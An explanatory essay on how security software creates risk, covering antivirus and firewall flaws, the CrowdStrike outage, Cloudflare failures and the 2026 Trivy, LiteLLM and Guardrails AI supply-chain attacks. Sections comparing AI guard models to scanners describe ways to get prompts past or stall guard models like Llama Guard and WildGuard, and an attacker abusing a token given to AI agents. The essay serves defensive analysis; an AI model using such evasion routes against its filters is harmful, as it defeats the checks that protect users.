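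In May 2026 Trend Micro disclosed a flaw in Apex One that could let an attacker use the product's server to send malicious code to the computers it protects. The attacker first needed administrator credentials for the server, and Trend Micro had seen at least one attempt to exploit the flaw, according to Help Net Security's *Actively exploited Trend Micro Apex One flaw gets CISA warning (CVE-2026-34926)*.

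| Product | What an attacker needed first | What the flaw allowed | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISS firewalls, 2004 | An internet connection | Control of the computer | Up to 12,000 computers |
| Symantec and Norton, 2016 | A way to send the victim a file or link | Full control of the computer | None known by July 2016 |
| Defender (BlueHammer, RedSun), 2026 | A way to run programs on the computer | Full control of the computer | Yes |
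| Apex One console, 2025 | Network access to the console | Running commands on the server | Yes |
| Apex One server, 2026 | Administrator credentials | Sending malicious code to managed computers | At least one attempt |

Both times, Trend Micro protected customers of its hosted version first. In 2025 those customers were protected by 31 July, while companies running their own servers had to use a stopgap tool and wait for a patch that Trend Micro expected around mid-August. A hosted service can be a single point of failure, but its owner can also repair it for everyone at once.

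### Were the users worse off?

None of this proves that people would have been safer without security software. Proving it would require comparing the attacks that exploited the software with the attacks it stopped.

Suppose ordinary malware would damage 10% of unprotected computers in a year, and an antivirus program stops 80% of it. The program then saves 8 computers in every 100. Assuming all attacks do equal damage, its users would be worse off only if attackers broke into more than 8% of their computers each year through the program's own flaws. There were no known break-ins through Symantec's 2016 flaws.

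Witty is harder to judge. For the owners whose computers it infected, the firewall probably did more harm than good that month, since no earlier widespread worm was designed to destroy data. But Shannon and Moore didn't measure how many other attacks ISS firewalls had blocked over the years, or how many ISS customers had updated in time. They still called buying antivirus and firewall software the best that anyone could expect of ordinary users.

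The Defender attacks also give some evidence in the product's favour. Intruders who stop Defender from updating presumably do so because it hinders them. BlueHammer and RedSun only help someone who is already on the computer, so Defender didn't let these intruders in, though it did help them take control. Without it, some of them would have looked for another Windows flaw to take control with.

The number of published flaws is also a poor measure of danger. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026), a study by Microsoft researchers, found that real attacks concentrate on a small share of recorded vulnerabilities. Most flaws are never exploited, but some in security products are, as the Apex One list shows.

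I think the reply is right about the average user, but it leaves out how the losses are distributed. Antivirus software prevents many small, separate losses but creates a small risk of one enormous loss that hits all its customers at once, as in the example of a thousand services with one filter. Ormandy only advised companies to remember that antivirus software gives attackers more code to attack; he didn't tell them to remove it.

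### Sandboxes and least privilege

Makers of security software can keep most of the benefit and remove some of the risk. Ormandy recommended running the risky code in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can do. (People also use the word for a place to run a suspicious program and watch what happens, which is a different tool.)

A sandboxed scanner has two parts. The first unpacks and reads files but has no permission to change other files or use the network. It passes its verdict to a second, much smaller part, which can delete files but never reads their contents. An attacker who exploits a buffer overflow in the first part controls a program that can do very little, and needs another flaw to escape the sandbox. Symantec had done almost the opposite by putting unpacking code in the Windows kernel.

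This is an example of least privilege, the rule that each part of a system should have only the access it needs. Symantec's advisory recommended the same rule to its customers, but they could do little about privileges that Symantec had built into its product. It also recommended running both a firewall and antivirus software. That is reasonable advice against ordinary malware, but following it means installing more of the kind of software Symantec had just repaired.

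A sandbox doesn't stop every attack. One of the Defender flaws that Microsoft fixed in May 2026 was in how Defender followed links to files before opening them. A sandbox around the code that reads files might not have helped, because the danger was that Defender would use its own high privileges on the wrong file. An attacker who controls a sandboxed scanner may be able to make it report that malware is clean.

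Defender installs updates automatically by default, which shortens the time an attacker has to use a published flaw. But automatic updates can also spread a supplier's mistake to all its customers at once, as CrowdStrike's did. Help Net Security notes that Microsoft Security Essentials, an older product that uses Defender's scanning engine, still runs on some old computers but no longer receives updates.

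### How much a guard model resembles a virus scanner

Like a virus scanner, a guard model reads input from attackers, and the same one can run in many services. But it usually has far less power. Someone who completely fooled Llama Guard in Cloudflare's gateway could get a harmful prompt through or a harmless one blocked, but couldn't use the verdict to delete a file or steal a key.

A worm like Witty couldn't spread through guard models just by fooling them. It would need a flaw in the ordinary software that runs the model, turns text into tokens and manages memory. That software can have the same kinds of bugs as the ISS and Symantec products. Plain text is simpler to handle than compressed archives, so it should leave fewer places for such bugs, but a guardrail that also accepts images or documents needs code to decode them, which makes it more like an antivirus scanner.

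Attackers may also be able to stop a guard model from working without taking it over, as some of LatchBio's long inputs did to WildGuard. If a gateway fails open, such an input could go through unchecked. If it fails closed, an attacker could send many such inputs to slow down or block the service for everyone else.

The comparison with antivirus software fits AI gateways much better, because they handle keys and private text, which makes them targets more like the Apex One server. Guardrail frameworks are in between. They often run inside the application and have the same access it does, and some have had code-execution flaws.

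An operator can limit a guard model's power by running it on a separate machine or in a sandbox, without keys or internet access, and letting the gateway accept only a label or score from it. This should be easier than sandboxing a virus scanner, because a guard model only has to read the text it receives. Some setups give their checks more power than this. For example, an attacker who took over one of LiteLLM's custom checks could rewrite requests as well as change verdicts.

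Restricting a guard model's access doesn't make it more accurate, though, so a prompt that gets past Llama Guard will also get past a sandboxed copy.

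## The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

Security software can also bring down the computers it protects when nobody is attacking it. On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), but many ran critical services for large organisations. Geller (2026) lists airlines, banks, hospitals, stock markets and emergency services among those affected. Delta Air Lines cancelled more than 7,000 flights. IT Brew's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress for July outage* (2024) reported an estimate by the insurer Parametrix that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies $5.4 billion.

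### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, runs a program called a sensor on each protected computer. CrowdStrike released new versions of the sensor's code in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Between versions, CrowdStrike sent out Rapid Response Content, small files of patterns that the sensor used to detect suspicious behaviour. CrowdStrike did not release these files in stages, and a customer's choice of version did not affect them, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024).

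In February 2024, version 7.11 of the sensor added a way to detect attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to each other. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the definition of this feature listed 21 fields, but the code supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed the mismatch for almost five months because every pattern had a wildcard in the 21st field, which matches anything, so the sensor never needed the missing value.

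CrowdStrike had several chances to catch the mistake. Its automated tests used 12 fixed cases, the feature passed a stress test in March, and the first four patterns that CrowdStrike sent to customers worked normally. But all of these used the wildcard, so more checks of the same kind would not have caught the mistake.

On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more patterns, one of which required a particular value in the 21st field. A validation program approved it because the program was also built on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values. CrowdStrike trusted that check and the earlier successes, and didn't run the new patterns through the sensor's own code before releasing them.

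When a sensor used the new pattern, it tried to read a 21st value, past the end of the list, in memory it couldn't access. Such an error in an ordinary program usually crashes only that program, but this part of the sensor ran in the Windows kernel, so the whole computer crashed.

### A 78-minute fix and a ten-day recovery

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. The file did not affect Macs, Linux machines, or computers that were offline for those 78 minutes. Windows computers that had version 7.11 or later and downloaded the file were exposed, whichever company owned them. Staying a version behind did not protect customers unless that version was older than 7.11.

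Withdrawing the file didn't repair the computers that had already crashed. CrowdStrike's driver loads early in startup so it can stop malware that also starts early. On many machines the driver read the bad file and crashed Windows again before the computer could download the good one. CrowdStrike advised customers to restart with a network cable plugged in, because a wired connection starts working sooner than Wi-Fi. If that failed, somebody had to repair the machine by hand, and might need a recovery key if the disk was encrypted with BitLocker, which is built into Windows.

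CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July. By 29 July the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been in the week before the update, and the difference was within the normal weekly variation.

CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* concluded that attackers couldn't have used the bug to run their own code or gain higher privileges. This is the company's judgement of its own product, though it says outside experts reviewed the work. Criminals still took advantage of the confusion, and within days CrowdStrike was warning customers about fake recovery manuals and fake Falcon updates that installed information-stealing software.

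### How fast an update should spread

Fast updates can be worth the risk because a threat may spread faster than a company can test its response. The Witty worm, for example, reached most of its victims within 45 minutes. A staged rollout sends an update to a small group first, then to larger groups if nothing goes wrong. This limits the damage from a faulty update, but the later groups wait longer for protection.

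Suppose a company protects a million computers, and one update in 10,000 crashes every computer that installs it. If the company sends each update to everyone at once, an update crashes 100 computers on average. Suppose it instead sends each update to 1% of the computers for the first hour, to 10% for the next three hours, and then to the rest. If the first group always reveals a fault, the average falls to one.

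But the average computer waits about 3.7 hours for the update. If a crash and a break-in are equally bad, the staged rollout is better as long as the new threat would break into fewer than about 27 of the million computers per hour. That threshold is lower if a break-in is worse than a crash, as it often is. Against a threat as fast as Witty, the company should update all the computers at once and accept the risk of crashes.

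The July 2024 update was much less urgent, since it was meant to gather information about possible new attack techniques. Its fault appeared the next time Windows notified the sensor of the relevant activity, so releasing the update to a small group of computers first and waiting briefly would probably have exposed it.

Staged rollout doesn't catch every fault, though. The mismatch between 21 fields and 20 values had already passed through a staged rollout in February, in sensor version 7.11. The early adopters couldn't have noticed it, because no pattern used the last field yet.

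### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft changed

CrowdStrike corrected the number of values and made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it. It also began testing every new pattern before release. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president, told a House subcommittee that the company now released each pattern to larger and larger groups, SecurityWeek reported.

By July 2025 the sensor could also detect repeated crashes and switch the computer to safe mode by itself, according to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025). Customers could set different update schedules for test machines, workstations and critical systems, or keep the patterns at a fixed version. This lets a hospital update its servers more cautiously than its office laptops, but some machines still have to receive each update first. If every customer chose the slowest schedule, the delay would not stop a bad update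 from reaching them all at the same time.

Microsoft's partner programme for security companies now requires them to release updates gradually and monitor the results, according to Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025). Microsoft also announced quick machine recovery, which lets it send repairs to computers that can't start. In a similar outage, this could replace much of the manual work that was needed in July 2024. However, it is on by default only in Windows 11 Home, and administrators have to enable it in the Pro and Enterprise editions, which CrowdStrike's business customers are more likely to use.

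Microsoft's most ambitious change is to let security products work outside the kernel, so that a crash is less likely to stop the whole computer. Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET told Geller that the severity of the outage would probably have been very different if Falcon had run outside the kernel. Geller wrote in March 2026 that customers might wait years for results, but the new platform became generally available on Windows 11 that November. Microsoft's *What's next* lists the first products, from Bitdefender and Sophos, for the end of 2026. CrowdStrike plans to support the platform in Falcon in early 2027, when Microsoft expects to have Defender in preview.

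CrowdStrike will keep using the kernel, though. Its chief technology innovation officer, Alex Ionescu, said the platform would "augment" Falcon's kernel-level protection. Two Windows experts gave Geller reasons to keep some security software there. Jeff Tang pointed out that a security program outside the kernel runs at the same level as the malware it is trying to stop, so the malware has an equal chance to disable it. Pavel Yosifovich said such a program might learn about a malicious process too late to block it.

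Microsoft says products on the new platform can block events as well as observe them, which should at least partly answer Yosifovich's objection. The initial release covers only some areas, including files, processes and the registry, where Windows keeps its settings. Anscombe expects some security software to stay in the kernel while the rest moves out.

### When an AI filter stops answering

A guard model running on a gateway's servers can't put a customer's laptop into a crash loop, but it can stop responding. When that happens, Cloudflare's gateway fails closed (blocks traffic) for customers who have set any hazard category to "block", and fails open (lets traffic through unchecked) for those who use only "flag". Cloudflare says this approach puts availability first. An earlier version of Cloudflare's page on this behavior gave only the rule for "block", so customers who used "flag" couldn't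 learn from it that their filter would fail open.

Suppose a thousand services share a filter that stops responding for two hours. Each service receives 1,000 requests an hour, and one request in a thousand is harmful. When working, the filter catches 70% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate ones.

| Over the two hours | Harmful requests that reach the models | Legitimate requests refused |
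|---|---|---|
| Filter working | 600 | about 20,000 |
| All services fail open | 2,000 | 0 |
| All services fail closed | 0 | 1,998,000 |

In this example, a service that fails closed refuses 999 legitimate requests for every harmful one it blocks. That is probably too many for a homework app whose model refuses most harmful requests anyway, but it could be justified for an agent that can move money. The example assumes that the mix of requests stays the same, but if attackers learn that a popular filter is down, services that fail open may receive many more harmful requests than usual.

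Even when the filter works, a "block" setting doesn't always stop a streamed answer. Cloudflare's gateway endpoints and REST API both enforce the check on the prompt, but only the gateway endpoints enforce it on a streamed answer. Two customers with identical settings can therefore get different protection if their apps use different interfaces. The protected customer also loses streaming, because the gateway endpoints deliver the answer in one piece. Cloudflare says full support for streaming is on its roadmap.

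### Two Cloudflare outages in 2025

There is no well-known outage or faulty update of an AI guardrail on the scale of CrowdStrike's. Smaller failures may attract little attention, especially if the filter fails open and users see no error. Workers AI, the hosting service behind Cloudflare's guardrails, has occasional problems. In June 2026, for example, Cloudflare reported possible errors in one of its hosted models, Google's Gemma 4, and took a little over two hours to resolve them.

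Workers AI had a much larger failure on 12 June 2025. Hartman and Desai (2025), in *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025*, report that every request to its models failed during an outage of almost two and a half hours. They don't mention the guardrails, but Llama Guard runs on Workers AI, so it presumably returned no verdicts. At the peak of the outage, choosing "block" or "flag" would have made little difference, because 97% of requests to the AI Gateway were failing anyway. The gateway and Workers AI both depended on Workers KV, a Cloudflare storage service that had lost part of its storage at an outside cloud provider.

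Other Cloudflare products handled the same outage in opposite ways. Access, which controls who can log in to a company's applications, failed closed and rejected all logins that depended on a user's identity. Engineers switched off some of the checks in Turnstile, which verifies that website visitors are human, so that people could get through. While those checks were off, someone could reuse a proof of being human.

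The closest parallel to CrowdStrike's faulty update came on 18 November 2025 and involved a machine-learning filter that scores web traffic to identify bots. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, explains that Cloudflare sends this filter a new configuration file every few minutes because attackers change their tactics quickly. A database change filled the file with duplicate entries, which pushed it over the filter's limit of 200 features (the traits it uses to judge a request). Cloudflare distributed the file across its whole network.

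Websites began returning errors at about 11:28 UTC. Cloudflare restored an older file and restarted the software, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. The filter ran on Cloudflare's own machines, so nobody had to visit millions of computers to fix it. A bad update to a hosted guard model should be similarly quick to undo.

The bad file had two effects because Cloudflare was moving its customers from old software to new. The new software returned errors. The old software kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked suspected bots turned away many real visitors.

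That second effect is a problem for AI guardrails too, since rules for failing open or closed apply only when a filter gives no answer. If an update made a shared guard model classify every prompt as safe, even a gateway set to block prompts when the filter fails would let them all through. The operator would see no errors, only an unexplained drop in blocked requests. Regularly sending the filter a few prompts that it should block would reveal the problem sooner. Testing each new version alongside the old one before relying on its results could catch the problem before any customer lost protection.

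## From the Trivy scanner to the LiteLLM gateway, 2026

CrowdStrike's update crashed its customers' computers by accident, but an attacker who breaks into a software supplier can use updates to send malware on purpose. The most famous supply-chain compromise of this kind happened at SolarWinds, an American company that makes network-monitoring software. Attackers, whom the US government later identified as Russian intelligence, altered the company's build system to add a backdoor (a hidden way in) to its product. In 2020 SolarWinds signed the altered software and sent it out as a normal update, which up to 18,000 customers installed.

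The attacker behind the backdoor in XZ Utils, a free compression tool included in most Linux systems, joined the project instead of breaking in. Somebody using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years doing useful work on it, became a maintainer, and added the backdoor in February 2024. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it about five weeks later, after noticing that logins on a test machine took half a second longer than usual. By then the backdoor had reached only a few versions of Linux, most of them experimental.

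In March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP went from compromising the Trivy security scanner to compromising the LiteLLM AI gateway in five days, mostly by using credentials stolen from one victim to break into the next.

### The credentials left over from February

Trivy is a free scanner that checks software for known vulnerabilities. The security company ARMO describes it as the most widely used open-source scanner of its kind for cloud software. Developers usually run it in a build pipeline, a set of automated steps that test a program, package it and often publish it.

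In late February, an attacker exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's pipeline and stole a powerful access token, which works like a password for software. A tool that looks for such mistakes had found this one months earlier, but nobody had fixed it, according to BoostSecurity's *AquaSecurity's Trivy Supply Chain Compromise Incident Response Guide* (2026). Kaspersky's *Supply chain attack via Trivy and LiteLLM* attributes the attack to TeamPCP, while OpenSourceMalware's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026) attributes it to an automated bot whose link to the group nobody has confirmed.

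Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but didn't cancel all the old ones at once. The vulnerability record, reproduced in NixOS's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain briefly compromised*, explains that the replacement took a few days, during which the attacker could have used a still-valid credential to steal the new ones. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) confirms that the attacker still had access afterwards.

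### From Trivy to LiteLLM

On 19 March, at about 17:43 UTC, TeamPCP used its remaining access to attack Trivy's users. The group got Trivy's release system to publish a malicious version of the scanner, 0.69.4, and replaced the code behind existing versions of two GitHub Actions, which are ready-made steps that developers add to their pipelines. A version number on GitHub is normally a label that the project's owner can point to different code. TeamPCP moved 76 of the 77 labels on the main Action to malware, so even pipelines set to use a version from years ago got the malicious code.

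The malware ran first and the real scan followed, so the results looked normal. The malware collected cloud credentials, developers' server login keys, database passwords and any other secrets the pipeline could reach. Aqua removed the malicious program after a little over three hours, but the main Action remained dangerous for about twelve.

The stolen secrets made several further attacks possible. Some belonged to developers who published JavaScript packages on the npm registry. From 20 March, a worm used those credentials to infect other packages the same developers controlled. On 22 March, TeamPCP attacked Aqua again, publishing two more malicious Trivy images (ready-to-run copies of the program) and making some of Aqua's internal code public. OpenSourceMalware traced the exposed code to an automated account with administrator access to Aqua's public and internal projects.

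On 23 March, malware similar to that used in the Trivy attack turned up in two GitHub Actions from Checkmarx, another security company, and in two of its extensions for code editors. It stole secrets from the pipelines that ran Checkmarx's scans. OpenSourceMalware attributes this break-in to credentials stolen earlier but doesn't say which ones, so the evidence for this link is weaker than for the others. There is also no good evidence that the Checkmarx attack led to the one on LiteLLM the next day.

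LiteLLM traces its compromise to Trivy. *Security Townhall Updates*, by its chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), describes three weaknesses in LiteLLM's pipeline. The pipeline installed Trivy without pinning its version, all the steps shared one environment, and the credentials for publishing LiteLLM were permanently available there. Trivy could therefore read those credentials, although a scanner only needs to read the code it checks.

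At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers used the stolen publishing token to upload a malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.82.7, directly to PyPI. Thirteen minutes later, they uploaded another, 1.82.8. Version 1.82.7 ran its malware when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway code, while 1.82.8 ran it whenever Python started, even for programs that didn't use LiteLLM. Both versions searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

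Callum McMahon, a research scientist at FutureSearch, discovered the malware when his computer began running out of memory. An add-on for his code editor had installed LiteLLM without his asking.

The campaign continued on 27 March, when attackers published malicious versions of a Python package from the communications company Telnyx, probably with a token they had stolen through LiteLLM. In late April, Microsoft (2026) reported that the campaign had reached a tool from the password manager Bitwarden and the published images of KICS, a Checkmarx scanner. A malicious release of the guardrail framework Guardrails AI appeared in May.

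### Scanning more often meant more exposure

Scanning code after every change is usually good practice, but during the Trivy attack, every scan with a compromised version ran the malware.

The altered versions of the main GitHub Action were dangerous for about 12 hours. A team that used one of them and scanned once a week, at a random time, had a 7% chance of scanning during those hours. With one scan a day the chance was 50%, and a team that scanned every hour was certain to run the malware at least ten times. A company with many projects was also worse off than a company with one, since each project's pipeline might hold different keys.

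Teams that scan rarely find ordinary vulnerabilities later, so scanning less often isn't safer in general. How much a team lost depended on what its scanner could reach. An antivirus program needs wide access, but Trivy didn't need LiteLLM's publishing keys. LiteLLM could have scanned just as often in an environment without those keys, and the malware would have found much less.

### Why attackers want an AI gateway

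A gateway such as LiteLLM usually holds a key for each AI provider, so one compromised gateway could give an attacker access to a company's accounts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Google.

The attacker can sell access to those accounts or use the models at the victim's expense, which security researchers call "LLMjacking". A gateway may also hold logs of prompts and answers, and keys to the company's cloud systems. Trend Micro doesn't think TeamPCP set out to attack AI infrastructure. LiteLLM was compromised because it used Trivy, but the keys it held made it valuable to the attackers.

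Some gateways are easy to break into without any supply-chain attack. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports a scan by the cloud security company Wiz of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways that anyone on the internet could reach. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login. The researchers also found that a logged-in user could exploit LiteLLM's custom guardrails to run code with full control of the machine, a flaw recorded as CVE-2026-59821. An operator who adds a custom check to stop harmful prompts might not expect the software that runs it to endanger every key on the gateway.

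### Downloads, repositories and victims

In its incident report on the March attack on LiteLLM, the package registry PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two malicious versions it had distributed. That is about 780 a minute, compared with LiteLLM's usual 1,500 to 2,000. PyPI concluded that 40–50% of installations didn't pin a version, so they took the newest one.

Download counts don't measure the number of victims. One company's pipeline may download the same package hundreds of times in a morning, while a developer may download it once and copy it to hundreds of servers.

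Sources disagree about how long the malicious LiteLLM packages were available. LiteLLM said they were live for about 40 minutes. PyPI counted 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, which is much more convincing because nobody reported the malware until 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. Kaspersky gives about five hours, apparently counting until LiteLLM and PyPI had finished deleting the packages.

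The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing 'TeamPCP' Supply-Chain Campaign* (2026) lists the projects compromised as of 27 March: Trivy, LiteLLM, Checkmarx's tools, Telnyx and npm packages from five publishers. It doesn't give the number of organisations that installed them. Only estimates of that number exist, including one by the security company Resecurity that Security Arsenal (2026) reported in August.

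| Figure | Where it comes from | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Over 119,000 | PyPI, from its own records | Downloads of the two malicious LiteLLM versions |
| 2,038 | Resecurity, relayed by Security Arsenal | Code repositories with credentials exposed through LiteLLM |
| Over 20,000 | Unnamed experts cited by Kaspersky | Repositories that might be vulnerable |
| Over 500,000 | The attackers, also cited by Kaspersky | Accounts they claim to have stolen |

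These figures measure different things, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. The attackers had reason to exaggerate, and "potentially vulnerable" repositories may include many that never ran the malware. It is reasonable to say that the campaign exposed credentials at many organisations, but not to say how many.

### The second LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process within a week of the March attack. According to Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, the project moved security scans into isolated environments, put testing and publishing in separate repositories, stopped using permanent credentials to publish on PyPI and began signing its Docker images. On 21 October, the new process built, signed and published a malicious version of LiteLLM.

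The mistake that made this possible happened five months earlier, on 27 May, when somebody at LiteLLM accidentally put a file containing a master key in a public repository. Jensen and Wang (2026) recount in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that the company noticed quickly, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key.

The master key gave access to an experimental system in which AI agents proposed changes to LiteLLM's code. To let them do this, LiteLLM had given the agents an unrestricted GitHub token from the organisation owner's account. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to take the token. Because the owner had completed two-factor authentication when creating the token, GitHub didn't require a second proof of identity, even for sensitive changes.

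With the owner's access, the attacker ran jobs that collected other secrets from LiteLLM's repositories, including the tokens of two engineers. The attacker also searched other internal systems, mainly for keys to AI providers. Jensen and Wang don't identify the attacker or attribute the October attack to TeamPCP.

The release repository was harder to change. The attacker first proposed an edit that would make it fetch LiteLLM from a malicious repository, but couldn't get the necessary approval. So the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the protections and made the edit.

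A release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week the company had relaxed the rule to publish updates faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker had stolen two engineers' tokens and used one to start the release and the other to approve it. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that the stricter rule might not have stopped the attack, because someone with the owner's access could have removed it. They think the attacker preferred the engineers' accounts because the records would look less suspicious.

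Version 1.107.0 appeared on PyPI at about 11:40 UTC. LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00 and had PyPI block it by 13:23, after about an hour and three-quarters. The malicious Docker images stayed available for about two hours and 40 minutes, until 14:20, partly because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them.

This malware targeted the gateway's most valuable contents more directly. According to an analysis by the company SafeDep, described in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026), it took the AI providers' keys from LiteLLM's own database, along with cloud credentials and passwords saved in browsers. It also installed a backdoor. LiteLLM says that customers who used its private enterprise release weren't affected.

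### Which defences would have worked

Some defences stop a supplier from publishing malware, and others protect users after publication. The table applies five defences to the three main releases.

| Defence | Trivy, 19 March | LiteLLM, 24 March | LiteLLM, 21 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users pin the exact contents | Protects them | Protects them | Protects them |
| Supplier replaces every exposed credential | Prevents the release | Prevents it if done in time | Prevents the release |
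| Short-lived publishing credentials | Probably prevent the release | Prevent the release | Already introduced, didn't help |
| Separate systems for scans and releases | Little effect | Prevent the release | Already introduced, didn't help |
| Users check that the official pipeline built it | Catches only part of the attack | Catches the release | Misses the release |

**Version pinning** worked best when users pinned the software's contents instead of a version number. A pipeline can identify a file by its hash, a long number calculated from the contents, which changes if anybody alters the file. TeamPCP could move Trivy's version labels, but it couldn't make old hashes refer to new code. BoostSecurity notes that images pinned by hash were safe.

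Wiz found that some older versions of the main Trivy Action fetched the other Action without pinning it, so a user who had pinned one of those versions by hash could still have run the malware. Aqua also warned that GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the altered versions, possibly because the attackers had locked them after making their changes.

Hashes can also give false reassurance. Python's installer checks a package against the hashes listed inside it, and the malicious LiteLLM packages passed because the attackers had listed hashes that matched their files. A lock file is more useful because it records the hash of the version the user chose earlier.

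In March, LiteLLM's official Docker image was safe because it pinned its components. In October, however, the attacker also published malicious official images and moved general labels such as "latest" and "main-stable" to them. Users who had pinned an earlier image by its hash were safe, but those who pulled the latest image during those hours got the malware.

Everybody has to update eventually, so PyPI also recommends a "cooldown", in which the installer ignores releases from the past few days. A three-day cooldown would have blocked all three malicious LiteLLM versions, but not the XZ Utils backdoor, which went unnoticed for five weeks, or the SolarWinds one, which went unnoticed for months. A cooldown also delays security fixes unless users make an exception for them, and it works only if somebody else finds the malware in the meantime.

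**Replacing every exposed credential** could have prevented each of the three releases. Aqua left some credentials working after February, and LiteLLM left its master key working after May. The March case is less clear-cut because LiteLLM first had to realise that an automatic scan had exposed its token. Aqua published advice for Trivy users on 20 March, and the stolen token was still valid on 24 March. If LiteLLM's pipeline ran the malicious scanner on the 19th, as OpenSourceMalware reports, the company had about four days to cancel the token.

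Replacing every exposed credential is hard. A supplier has to work out everything a stolen credential could open, including other credentials, and cancel all the exposed ones before the attacker can use one to steal the replacement for another. After the October attack, LiteLLM stopped trying to judge which tokens were at risk and began cancelling every one it had.

**Short-lived credentials** make this easier because a stolen one soon expires. PyPI's Trusted Publishing system gives a project's pipeline a temporary credential for each release. If LiteLLM had used it in March, the Trivy malware would have had no permanent PyPI token to steal.

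*Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026), in which Mozilla.ai promotes a competing product, goes further and claims that with this system a compromised developer account can't publish a malicious package. The October attack is a clear counterexample, because the attacker could use a stolen developer account to make the pipeline publish, without needing LiteLLM's publishing credential. Short-lived credentials might still have helped earlier in that attack, if LiteLLM had given its AI agents a temporary token with limited access instead of the owner's token.

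Separate build systems would have prevented the Trivy scanner from accessing LiteLLM's publishing keys in March. By October LiteLLM had separated its build systems, and the attacker's first attempt to change the release repository failed. But the separation still failed because one account controlled both systems.

Aqua's experience was similar. Its commercial products come from a separate system that shares no credentials with the open-source project, and Aqua found no sign that the attackers had reached them. Its internal code shared an administrator account with the public projects and was exposed.

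**Signed provenance** is a digitally signed record of where and how a piece of software was built. It would have helped against the March LiteLLM packages because the attackers uploaded them directly, without matching code in LiteLLM's repository. A user's installer could have rejected them for lacking a record from the official pipeline. PyPI supports such records, but they protect only people who check them.

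The official pipeline built LiteLLM's malicious October release, so its signature was genuine. The same was true of SolarWinds. In the Trivy attack, the altered Actions lacked the signatures that the originals had, but Trivy's own release system published the malicious scanner. A more detailed record might have shown that the LiteLLM release came from an unfamiliar repository, if somebody had told the installer which repository to expect.

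In November, LiteLLM replaced its stored signing key, which somebody could steal, with a system that doesn't need one. But an attacker who again controlled the release pipeline could still get a valid signature.

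## The malicious Guardrails AI release of May 2026

People install Guardrails AI, a free guardrail framework, to make their AI applications safer. On 11 May 2026, seven weeks after the first LiteLLM compromise, an attacker published a version of Guardrails AI that contained credential-stealing malware.

### What the package does

Developers using Guardrails AI build "guards" out of validators, each of which checks for one kind of problem. An input guard checks the prompt before it reaches the model, and an output guard checks the answer. In an example from PyPI's *guardrails-ai*, one guard has two validators, one checking for competitors' names and the other for toxic language. A rude sentence about Apple's new iPhone fails both. The framework can also make a model answer in a fixed format that other software can read.

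Guardrails AI had 76 projects on PyPI by July 2026. One is a validator that accepts only text exactly two words long, while others run guard models, including an early version of Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma. Two services that use the framework may therefore also share a guard model.

Guardrails AI is much less popular than LiteLLM. depscope's *guardrails-ai* lists about 54,000 downloads a week in spring 2026, or roughly five a minute, compared with LiteLLM's usual 1,500 to 2,000. But Guardrails AI often runs in places that hold API keys and cloud credentials, as the security company Gurucul points out in *Malicious Payload Delivery Discovered in Guardrails-AI PyPI Package*. LiteLLM is also one of the 55 packages that Guardrails AI depends on, so developers who install Guardrails AI get LiteLLM's code too.

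### From a stolen token to a malicious release

According to Gurucul's summary of the project's security advisory, the attacker used an employee's stolen GitHub access token to start automated jobs in several of the company's repositories. Those jobs exposed the secrets the company used to publish its software, and the attacker used them to upload version 0.10.1 to PyPI at about 6 p.m. Pacific time.

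The attacker had added about 15 lines of code to one file. The code ran whenever an application loaded the package, and on Linux machines it downloaded and started a second program from an outside server. Gurucul found no changes to any other file, so the validators should have worked as they did in version 0.10.0.

Researchers identified the malware within about two hours, according to the project's advisory, which appears in OSV's *GHSA-xmpw-2vmm-p4p6* (2026). The timing fits SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026), which named the package in an update at about 8:05 p.m. Pacific time. PyPI then quarantined the project. A quarantine stops people from easily installing a project that administrators think may be harmful, according to PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024). This one also blocked the clean versions. StableBuild's *guardrails-ai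 0.1.3* shows that even that early release was unavailable from around 12 May. The advisory told users to install version 0.10.0 from GitHub in the meantime.

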